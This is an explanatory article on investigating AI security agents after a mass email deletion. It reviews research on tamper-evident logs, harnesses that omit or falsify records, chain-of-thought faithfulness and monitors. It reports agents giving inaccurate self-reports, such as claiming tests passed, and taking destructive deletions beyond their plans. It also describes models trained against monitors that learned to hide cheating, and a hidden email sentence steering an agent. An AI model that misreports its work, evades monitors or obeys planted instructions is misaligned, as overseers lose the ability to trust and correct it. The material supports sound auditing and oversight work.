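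The recorder first converts each event to a standard sequence of bytes, so that the same content always has the same hash. It then adds the event to a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, typically of 100 events. For batch t, it anchors the value R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1)), where M_t is the root of that batch's tree. Because each anchored value depends on the previous one, a missing batch leaves a visible gap. Only these 32-byte values and pointers to their predecessors go onto a public blockchain. The contents stay in encrypted storage with a separate key for each event, so an auditor investigating three events can receive three keys. An auditor who obtains the key for a whole batch, perhaps through a court order, can read all of it.

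The researchers tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those to the final event because each entry in this design stores only the previous entry's hash, and no later entry held the final event's hash. The Merkle batches detected tampering with the final event too, but not a fork, in which an operator shows two people different histories that are each consistent. Anchoring detected the fork at all ten positions.

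The paper reports that the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but its measurements show that these are totals. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Signing an anchor took around 30 milliseconds but happened only once per batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Most of the events were synthetic, but the added time is clearly small compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

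Few SOCs need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamp service or public log may be cheaper and simpler when both parties have agreed on an auditor. They argue for a blockchain in disputes between organisations that never agreed whom to trust, such as when a supplier claims that the SOC destroyed its invoices and then altered the log.

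The paper also excludes completeness from the system's goals. If an action never reaches the recorder, the chain, the tree and the anchor will all still verify even though it is missing.

### False entries under a valid seal

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a seal reveals a false record when the harness itself writes it. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and modified aider to falsify that record in 28 runs. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a false statement from the model that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records. It had worked correctly, since nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

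*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that stronger seals on a log would not reveal whether actions are missing from it. The proof compares two possible histories of one month. In one, the agent sends three emails, all with approval. In the other, it also sends a fourth without approval and leaves it out of its log. Both histories produce the same log, with the same signatures and anchored hash. Any rule based only on this log must therefore give the same verdict on both, although the claim "a person approved every email" is true of the first and false of the second. The only sound verdict is that the log can't settle the claim. The proof assumes that the harness can omit actions from the log, which is hard to dispute.

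Such a claim is easier to disprove than to support. One email sent without approval disproves it, if the investigator has a reliable record of the email and a complete record of approvals. In Zhao's constructed example, the agent's chat window logged an employee's confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no permission covering that email. The policy required a permission from the server, so the confirmation did not count. In the invoice case, an approval recorded only by the harness is therefore no more reliable than the rest of the harness's log.

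A harness can leave gaps in the record even when it isn't designed to mislead. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) notes that a harness may never run a command the model requested, and that the agent's own trace may not show this.

Dai and colleagues found a clear example in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that they ran without modification. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends several at once, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the refusal. It treats some calls with unexpected arguments the same way. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 records lacked at least one call, and 37 of 412 calls were missing (412 is also, by coincidence, the number of deleted emails). SWE-agent had not carried out the missing calls, so the records left out attempts but no effects. But an investigator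 asking why an agent deleted 412 emails would want to know that it had first tried something else.

Such gaps were uncommon in other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. But a reader can't tell from a record alone whether it is misleading.

The same researchers audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for coding, and looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, one of them with a checksum. A language model made these judgements and had to cite the relevant lines of code. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the standard. Human reviewers checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The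 sample did not include commercial SOC agents, so the result is not evidence about them, but it is a reason to ask their vendors whether they keep such a record.

### What readers notice

An experienced reader might still be able to spot a false record from its contents. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses on fourteen software-repair tasks. Eight tasks reproduced faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. Each harness attempted each task twice, for up to seven minutes, which gave 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers then ran another 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they tested on only three of the harnesses.

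Three models and a panel of human volunteers read records from the runs. Along with the harness's record, readers usually received the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes, both from outside that record. The models had to name the fault, say whether anyone had altered the record, and quote the passages they relied on. They also had to mark whether each passage was corroborated, meaning it rested on something other than the agent's own words. A fixed rule was then used to check who had written each passage.

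| Reader | Named the fault | Own evidence called corroborated | Corroborated under the rule | Altered records noticed | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

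The records were useful, since models given only the final code named the fault in at most 17 percent of runs. Three human graders were somewhat stricter than the models that marked these answers, so the success rates may be a little high.

All three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The rule was also lenient, because it counted tool output as corroboration even when the harness itself had filed it. Only 16 to 22 percent of the quoted passages came from the two outside files. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude would again overrate its evidence by at least 10 points, and the gap was 30. A SOC that asks a model to review an agent's log should therefore not rely on the model's own account of how well the evidence supports its conclusion.

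For the alteration test, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy. They removed a passage, rewrote one (for instance, to turn a failed test into a passed one) or inserted an invented one. They refined the changes until Claude, shown both versions side by side, could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. DeepSeek still did slightly better than chance in the same comparison.

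Dai and colleagues call Claude the best reader because it detected about half of the altered records with few false alarms. Gemini detected far more, but it also flagged two in five clean records. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is 43.5 points for both models, so the choice between them depends on how much false alarms matter. They matter a lot in a SOC, where analysts already have too many alerts.

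Twenty people took part in the human panel for this test, and three of them judged each copy. By majority vote, they caught 37 percent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean ones. They did best on invented passages, catching 19 of 41, and worst on rewritten ones, catching 7 of 28. The participants were volunteers the researchers knew from their own institution, so trained investigators might do better, although a removed passage often leaves no evidence for even an expert to find.

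Claude's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked what had happened in the 14 runs with the invented sentence about passing tests, Claude repeated the sentence as the agent's own report in all of them, but it flagged all 14 records when asked whether they were faithful. Even when asked about faithfulness, it could not reliably detect omitted replies, flagging 7 of 14 records with omissions and 5 of 13 honest ones.

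### Comparing two accounts of a run

An outside record gives the investigator something to compare with the harness's version. Dai and colleagues built one from two positions that a harness can't avoid, its exchanges with the model and its actions on the machine. The comparison works as follows:

1. A logging proxy between the harness and the model saves every request and reply. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent runs, logs every program the agent starts and every file it changes. In later tests it also logged exit codes, the numbers with which programs report success or failure.
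2. A process outside the harness's control puts these entries into a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one. Another process copies the harness's record as it grows, so later edits to the file become visible.
3. A short program splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
4. The forward check looks for each unit of the outside record in the harness's record. A missing unit is an omission.
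5. The reverse check looks for each unit of the harness's record in the outside record. A unit without a match is an invention or a rewrite.
6. The program ignores text that a harness legitimately writes for itself, such as certain error messages. It identifies these exceptions by their position and structure, so an attacker can't qualify for one just by copying the wording.

Suppose the model in the invoice case requested 412 permanent deletions, but the harness logged a request for 375. The forward check would show that the request for 412 is missing from the harness's log, and the reverse check would show that the model never sent the request for 375. The investigator needs both findings because a missing request alone might be a lost entry, but together they suggest that the request for 375 was substituted for the real one.

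The comparison found all 28 falsehoods that aider's own hash chain had missed. A harder test used 115 altered records from the DeepSeek runs, which the researchers had not used to design the method. The checks detected 109 of the 115: 38 of 43 inventions, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions.

The false-alarm rate in that test is less certain because the researchers added exceptions after reading the records, which makes any method look better. The reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records with only the exceptions named beforehand, and one with the added exceptions. Most of the 37 false alarms had a harmless cause, which was that the harness never sent a final tool output back to the model.

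The GPT-5.5 runs avoided this problem because the researchers fixed every rule before the first run. The checks reported 64 of 66 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The forward check reported findings in 15 of those clean records, all correct, because they were SWE-agent's missing calls. The rules were strict enough to raise an alarm, since they flagged all 199 clean records from this test and the previous one when the researchers compared each with the outside record of a different task. On two more harnesses, added later under the same rules, the checks reported 52 of 56 alterations, and the reverse check raised no false alarms in 56 clean records.

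Dai and colleagues also gave a model the check's rules and asked it to insert fabricated passages that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine passage succeeded, because the check tested only whether a passage had occurred, not how often. The researchers added a one-line fix after the first round. It stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

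Giving a model the outside record worked much less well than comparing the two records mechanically. On the main set of runs, the outside record changed how often the models named the fault by no more than two points. The researchers did not test whether it helped the models find alterations.

### Where an outside record falls short

A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in its record, so the exchanges with the model will contain it too. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing failed software tests to passes before the results reached the model or the record. The exit codes revealed the falsification in all 11 runs in which it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs. In a SOC, a harness might falsely report to the model that the mail system had only soft-deleted the messages, and the log of exchanges with the model would contain the same false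 statement.

The reverse check can't verify prompts that the harness writes, because no other software recorded where they came from. It also can't verify the last tool output of a run if the harness never sends it to the model. The exit code shows whether that last program succeeded, but not what it printed. When an agent deletes email, that output may well be the list of messages the mail system removed.

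The organisation that runs the outside record could also falsify it. Model providers may hold an independent copy of the exchanges with the model. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the outside record exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72 and 74 percent of the calls. Even complete copies would not include the actions on the machine.

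The outside record adds moderate overhead. It needs about 1.08 times the space of the records it checks, although the researchers' version used 2.78 times the space because it saved repeated copies of some files. The proxy added about a millisecond per model call. The evidence for the outside record's accuracy still comes from one research group, five coding harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes.

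A SOC can't directly copy this arrangement for the 412 deletions, because they happened on the mail provider's servers. The mail system's log would have to be the record of actions, and an investigator would use message identifiers to check that each deletion in either log also appears in the other. A deletion found only in the mail log would still need an explanation. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway recorded four emails and the agent's signed log only three. The agent might have sent the fourth by another route, its log might have dropped the entry, or a person might have used the same account. Zhao doesn't choose between these explanations until another record, such as the identity of the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent the email.

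## What the agent says about its own actions

An agent may write a plan before it starts, reasoning before each answer or tool call, and a self-report at the end, such as "I removed the threat." An analyst is likely to read these texts before the log, because they are shorter and in plain English. But the model generates all three, so they need checking. The log can show whether the agent followed its plan and did what it reported. Checking a stated reason is harder, because no log lists the causes of a decision.

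### Plans compared with logs

Suppose the agent in the invoice case writes that it will search for copies of the reported email, read the matches, delete the phishing messages and notify the analyst. The log shows that it never read the matches. It searched, searched again with broader terms, deleted messages, sent a notification and closed the ticket.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured such departures in a collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, with 355,942 tool calls in total. They sorted planned steps and logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated what they call divergence:

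Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the list of planned steps, L is the log, and |P| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that occurs in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the invoice example, using action types that suit a mailbox, the plan is search, read, delete, notify. The log is search, search, delete, notify, close. The longest shared series is search, delete, notify, so the divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The result would also be 0.25 if the agent had read the messages but skipped the notification, although only skipping the reading puts the invoices at risk.

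In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, the mean divergence between the two was 0.36, and agents left out an average of 28 percent of their planned steps. A language model extracted the plans, and in a hand check of 50 passages, 81 percent of the extracted steps were in the text. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later had to correct the agent's code. This makes sense because a good investigation often changes course after the first search. A departure from the plan matters more if an analyst approved deleting messages because the plan included reading them first.

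### Testing reasoning text with hints and edits

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the action. Researchers often test it by introducing a cause of their own and checking whether the reasoning text mentions it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful text should mention it. A SOC could run a similar test by adding a note to an alert saying that an earlier analyst had dismissed it as a false alarm.

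In the other common test, researchers cut the reasoning text short, insert a mistake or replace the text with dots, and then have the model answer from the edited version. If the answer stays the same, the original text may have contributed little to that answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option was in the same position in every example question. The models then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. That year, Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

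By 2025, researchers were testing models trained to reason at length. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. The training seems to help, but DeepSeek-R1's two scores show that the rate also depends on the test. Neither score measures how much of the model's reasoning is true.

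Both kinds of test have other limits. A model that mentions every planted hint may still leave out other causes of its answer. Many hints also don't change the answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answers in 67 to 76 percent of cases despite a misleading cue, so a test based on changed answers uses only a minority of the runs.

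Editing a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes can give misleading results. The answer may change because the edited text is unlike anything the model would have written. It may also stay the same even though a deleted step mattered, because a model often has several internal ways to reach the same result and can use one when another is blocked.

### What happens when the model is an agent

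The early tests mostly put the hint in the user's message, but a SOC agent gets much of its evidence from tools, such as emails and log entries returned by a search. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the hint's location makes a difference. They asked 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download) about contested matters, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included a cue about the user's own views. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and was either a plain summary of the user's view or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

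For the answers that matched the cue, the researchers counted how many of the reasoning texts recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from a user message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the view from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tool results by at most 7 points.

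The rate of hidden influence depends on both how often answers follow the cue and how often the text records that influence. If 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and the texts for 30 of those 50 record following the cue, the influence is hidden in the other 20, which is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 of all answers.

These were questions about preferences, and the researchers wrote the tool calls in advance. Some answers may also have matched the cue by coincidence, in which case the cue had no influence for the reasoning to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model took no firm side without the cue, but they could not rule out coincidence. If the pattern holds in security work, reading an agent's reasoning text would be a poor way to detect whether a sentence that an attacker hid in an email had influenced it.

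An agent can also write one decision and carry out another. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured how often this happens in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker. The result depended heavily on how a program extracted the stated decision from the text:

| Model | Mismatch when a program searches free text | Mismatch when it reads a labelled decision |
|---|---|---|
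| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |

The free-text program searched for phrases such as "should raise" and used the last one it found. A model's reasoning often covers several options before reaching a choice, so the program frequently picked an option the model had rejected. This measurement error accounted for most of the apparent gap.

An investigator who searches a SOC agent's reasoning for "permanently delete" could make the same mistake. A labelled decision before each destructive tool call would remove the ambiguity. It would show that the agent carried out the choice it had just written, but not that the preceding reasons led to that choice.

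Wang found a larger gap between the reasoning and the decision. In a separate run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify staying in, the rule it was applying and its decision. In one hand, it estimated a 42 percent chance when it needed only 16.7 percent, and its rule was to raise if the difference exceeded 5 points. It called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Such contradictions made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors, compared with only 8 percent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's, and 99.5 percent of Haiku's were on the cautious side. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these contradictions from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of its decisions.

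This kind of error is relatively easy to catch because the inputs, the rule and the decision are all in writing. A SOC could similarly have its agent record the evidence for each message, the deletion rule and the decision, then use a program to check whether the decision follows from the evidence and the rule. This would catch a misapplied rule, but not a false statement that the agent had read the message.

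### The dispute over missing hints

Researchers disagree about what it means when reasoning text leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text alone is not an explanation. By their definition, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. It would therefore have to mention a hint that changed the answer, though it wouldn't have to describe every internal computation.

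Barez and colleagues also doubt that better prompts or larger models will solve the problem. A model processes many things in parallel, but its reasoning text gives a single sequence of steps, so the text may describe only one of several routes that contributed to an answer. Training has only partly reduced the problem, and people may still rely on the text. When Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, about 22 percent treated the text as an account of the model's computation in their methods or safety arguments.

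Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text must omit some things, but the reasons it includes may still have contributed to the answer. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80 percent of texts failed the hint test in every setting. They then ran two other tests on the failed texts.

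One test replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer for more than 20 percent of the texts in many settings, and for 60 percent in one. The other test trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the eligible texts passed. But a text passed if forgetting just one of its steps changed the answer, which is a lenient standard for an explanation.

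Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They generated 128 texts per question, kept those in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of texts with the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, one model reached almost 0.9, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or in marks beside the options, more attempts changed the score little. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise for the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness.

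I think this argument is a weak defence of any single text. If each text has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 texts will mention it about 89 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89. But a SOC investigating a deletion has only the text from the run that deleted the messages. Generating 15 more texts might suggest a cause to test, but it wouldn't make the original more complete.

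Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the reasoning text from the part that bypasses it. They found that the reasoning text can carry some of the effect without mentioning the hint. For example, a note from an earlier analyst might lead a SOC agent to write that a sender looks trustworthy, and that sentence might lead it to dismiss the alert. The sentence would be a real cause of the dismissal, but an investigator would still need to find the note to prevent the same mistake.

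Lack of space can't fully explain the omissions either, since Anthropic reports that the unfaithful texts in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues were on average much longer than the faithful ones. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning text is faithful, and both sides want other tests used alongside the hint test.

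### Monitorability and hard tasks

An agent's reasoning text can be useful even if it doesn't fully explain the agent's actions. Monitorability is how well a reader, often another model, can detect a particular kind of behaviour from that text. For example, the words "I'll delete everything and report success" would be enough to raise an alarm, even if the text left out most of what produced the plan.

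One argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning is that the model may be unable to complete a hard task without writing down intermediate steps. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, supports this. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

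Anthropic's account of the study by Chen and colleagues seems to contradict this, because faithfulness was lower on harder questions. The two results are compatible if faithfulness depends more on how hard the hint is to use than on how hard the question is. A hint such as "the answer is C" takes no reasoning to use, even on a hard question.

In a SOC, reasoning text would therefore be more informative about some mistakes than others. An agent that pieces together an intrusion from several logs may have to write down the connections it finds. An agent needs almost no reasoning to treat every message with "overdue invoice" in the subject line as phishing, so its text might reveal little about why it included the 37 genuine invoices. METR did not test security agents, so this is an inference from its results.

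Monitorability can also decline. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 and quoted by Gizmodo, reports that the model is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. A SOC that relies on a monitor should therefore retest the monitor whenever the agent's model changes.

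### When users see only a summary

Only 11.5 percent of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text. Its median length was 40 characters, about as long as "Searching the mail log for more copies." The researchers consider this consistent with the text being a summary rather than the full reasoning.

A summary can leave out more. If it doesn't mention the earlier analyst's note, the model may have left the note out of its reasoning, or the summarizing software may have dropped it. The customer can't tell which without the full text. A summary may also make hesitant reasoning look decisive, for example by leaving out a sentence in which the model considered whether some of the messages were real invoices.

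Customers can still run hint tests, but the results apply to the summary, not the underlying reasoning. They can't edit and replay the full reasoning because they don't have access to it. Results from open-weight models, whose full reasoning researchers can read, therefore don't directly apply to a commercial SOC agent that displays only summaries. Before buying one, a SOC should ask whether the provider keeps the full text, for how long, and whether it would release it after an incident.

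### Self-reports compared with logs

Self-reports are often much shorter than the work they describe. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call the share of logged actions that no statement in the report refers to omission:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions matched by a statement) / (all logged actions)

Suppose the agent in the invoice case had written a fuller self-report: "I found the copies, checked their contents and deleted them."

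| Text or record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | search, read, delete, notify |
| Log | search, search, delete, notify, close |
| Self-report | search, read, delete |

The report correctly mentions one search and the deletion, which are two of the five logged actions, so its omission is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. It leaves out the broader second search, which may have brought in the invoices. It also includes a reading step that never took place, but omission counts only missing actions.

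Across 5,115 coding sessions, mean omission was 0.906, so the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. The researchers then gave a model each report by itself and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored each list against the log with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when items are missing or invented. The mean score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. In the invoice example, two of the three listed steps are correct and they cover two of the five actions, so F1 is 0.5.

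The omission figure makes the reports look less complete than they are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four statements, each of which could match only one action. Even a perfectly accurate report of that length would have an omission of at least 1 − 4/59 = 0.93. The statement "I deleted 412 messages" would match only one action even if the agent had made 412 separate deletion calls. The recovery score is also a cautious estimate, because the researchers told the model not to add steps that an agent would normally take, whereas an experienced analyst would assume that a search came before the deletion.

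Even so, a self-report is a poor substitute for the log, and an unusually short one is only a weak sign of a problem. In sessions where developers later changed the agent's work, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher. The average omission rate counts all actions equally, so it doesn't show how often reports leave out destructive ones, which made up about 0.3 percent of the actions in the study.

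The same study tested whether self-reports drift towards the original plan. Its index is the share of the report's steps that also occur, in order, in the plan, minus the corresponding share for the log. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log. In the invoice example, all three reported steps are in the plan and two are in the log, so the index is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33.

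Over 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. When an agent had abandoned most of its plan, its report tended to be closer to the plan.

Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. The index can be positive only if the agent departs from its plan, because when an agent carries out every planned step in order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three lists, but this does not remove the built-in link. The drift may be real, but the correlation probably overstates it. It would be a serious problem if reports often included planned checks that the agent had skipped.

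The researchers also tried to measure how many statements in the reports were false. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported each statement, then checked 99 of its judgements by hand. In that sample, the model found support for 67 percent of the statements and the human coder for 36 percent. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.185, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35 percent unsupported statements. Most of the model's errors were accepting statements that the log did not support, so a SOC that has one model check another's reports could miss unsupported statements in the same way.

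The statements that failed the hand check often described outcomes. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log contained only searches through the test files. Another reported creating a request to merge code, but had only inspected existing work. In the invoice case, an agent would make the same error if it reported "No copies remain in any mailbox" without searching after the deletion. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each outcome to the action that verified it and marking any outcome without one.

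An agent's final message can contradict the log. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that all six models tested sometimes refused a harmful request in their final message after already making the forbidden tool calls.

### Asking the agent why

After finding the missing invoices, an analyst may well ask the agent, "Why did you do that?" The harness adds the question to the transcript and sends both to the model, which generates an answer as it would any other text, with no stored list of causes to consult. The model processes the earlier transcript again, so some of the original computation may influence the answer, but nothing ensures that the answer describes that computation. The connection between the two is even weaker if the harness has since shortened the transcript, removed the reasoning text or switched to a newer model.

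Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a stored pattern for numbers of roughly that size with a calculation. When asked how it had obtained the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The model could have given this common explanation of addition without any access to its own method. One example from arithmetic can't show how often agents give wrong reasons for their actions.

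People also invent reasons for their actions. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) compares stated reasoning with experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to a patient's right hemisphere, the patient stood up and walked. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not received the word, yet the patient still gave a fluent explanation for walking. The comparison shows that an explanation can be sincere but wrong, though it isn't evidence that language models work like brains.

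The wording of the question can also affect the answer. A question like "Did you delete these because the subject lines matched?" gives the model a possible reason that may not have been in the transcript. An angry question may produce an apology, which isn't evidence of the cause either. The same caution applies to the confession an agent wrote after the incident at the software company PocketOS.

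Asking an agent what it did is more useful than asking why, because the analyst can check the answer in the log. For example, if an analyst asks which search produced the list of 412 messages, the agent may point to the right entry. The agent's answer to "why" is best treated as a hypothesis to test, for instance by changing the suspected cause and running the agent again. Before asking any questions, the SOC should save the original transcript. It should then question a copy of the agent without access to tools, because an agent that can still delete messages might respond by trying to fix the problem.

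## Methods that test why an agent acted

Tests of a suspected cause work even if everything the agent wrote about itself is false. The cause may be an input to the classifier that raised the alert, evidence the agent read, a step in its written reasoning or a pattern in the model's internal activity. Many SOCs can test inputs and evidence themselves, but testing reasoning and internal activity usually requires access that only the model's developer has.

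### Feature attribution for alert classifiers

A classifier has often scored an alert before an agent sees it. Ndichu and colleagues define an alert filter as a function that takes a fixed list of numbers describing an alert and returns "pass" or "suppress". Feature attribution divides a classifier's score among input numbers like these. Two common methods are SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations).

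SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the classifier's score when only the features in the set S are available, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is how much feature i adds to the score. The first bracket weights each set so that φ_i is the average of these amounts over all possible orders of adding the features.

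Suppose a classifier scores the fake invoice on three features: a new sender, urgent wording and a link to a recently registered website. These are invented scores for each combination:

| Features available | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Sender | 0.30 |
| Wording | 0.20 |
| Link | 0.40 |
| Sender and wording | 0.60 |
| Sender and link | 0.60 |
| Wording and link | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.90 |

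With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. The new sender adds 0.20 to the empty set, 0.40 to wording, 0.20 to link and 0.40 to both together, so the three values are:

- Sender: 0.20/3 + 0.40/6 + 0.20/6 + 0.40/3 = 0.30
- Wording: 0.10/3 + 0.30/6 + 0.10/6 + 0.30/3 = 0.20
- Link: 0.30/3 + 0.30/6 + 0.30/6 + 0.30/3 = 0.30

The values add up to 0.80, exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Because each value is an average, an analyst who sees only 0.20 for urgent wording would not know that it adds 0.10 by itself but 0.30 when the sender is new.

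Most classifiers need a value for every input, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other emails, and the choice of those emails affects the result. LIME makes many altered copies of the alert, has the classifier score them, and fits a weighted sum to the scores, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weights are the explanation, and they can vary between runs because the alterations are random.

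Both methods explain the classifier's score, which may be wrong. In the invoice case, they could help explain why the reported email raised an alert, but not why the agent later decided to delete 412 messages.

An agent's run is hard to divide up in this way, since most of its inputs exist only because of its earlier steps. If the agent had not broadened its search, the 37 genuine invoices might never have reached the model. An investigator who removes the search but keeps its results is testing a situation that could not have occurred. The outcome is also a series of actions rather than a score, so the investigator has to choose what to measure, such as whether the agent deleted any genuine invoice.

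The number of combinations also grows quickly. Three features have 2^3 = 8 combinations, but 40 emails and log entries have 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, and each combination would need several complete runs because agents don't always behave the same way. Sampling combinations reduces the number of runs, but it still takes far more than testing one suspected cause. An engineer could instead apply attribution to a single tool call and measure how much each earlier word contributed to the choice of permanent deletion. This would take the earlier steps as given, so it couldn't explain why the invoices were on the list.

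### Counterfactual reruns

A counterfactual rerun tests what the agent would have done if one thing had been different. The investigator restores the mailboxes to their state before the run in a separate copy, so deletions do no harm, and loads the same model, instructions and tools. They run the agent many times with all the evidence and many times with one piece removed or changed, then compare how often it deletes in each case.

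Suppose one email in the invoice case contained a hidden sentence claiming that every "overdue invoice" message was fraudulent. With the sentence in place, the agent deletes genuine invoices in 18 of 20 runs. Without it, the agent deletes them in 5 of 20. The rates are 0.90 and 0.25, so the difference is 0.65, and the usual 95 percent interval is:

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) = 0.65 ± 0.23

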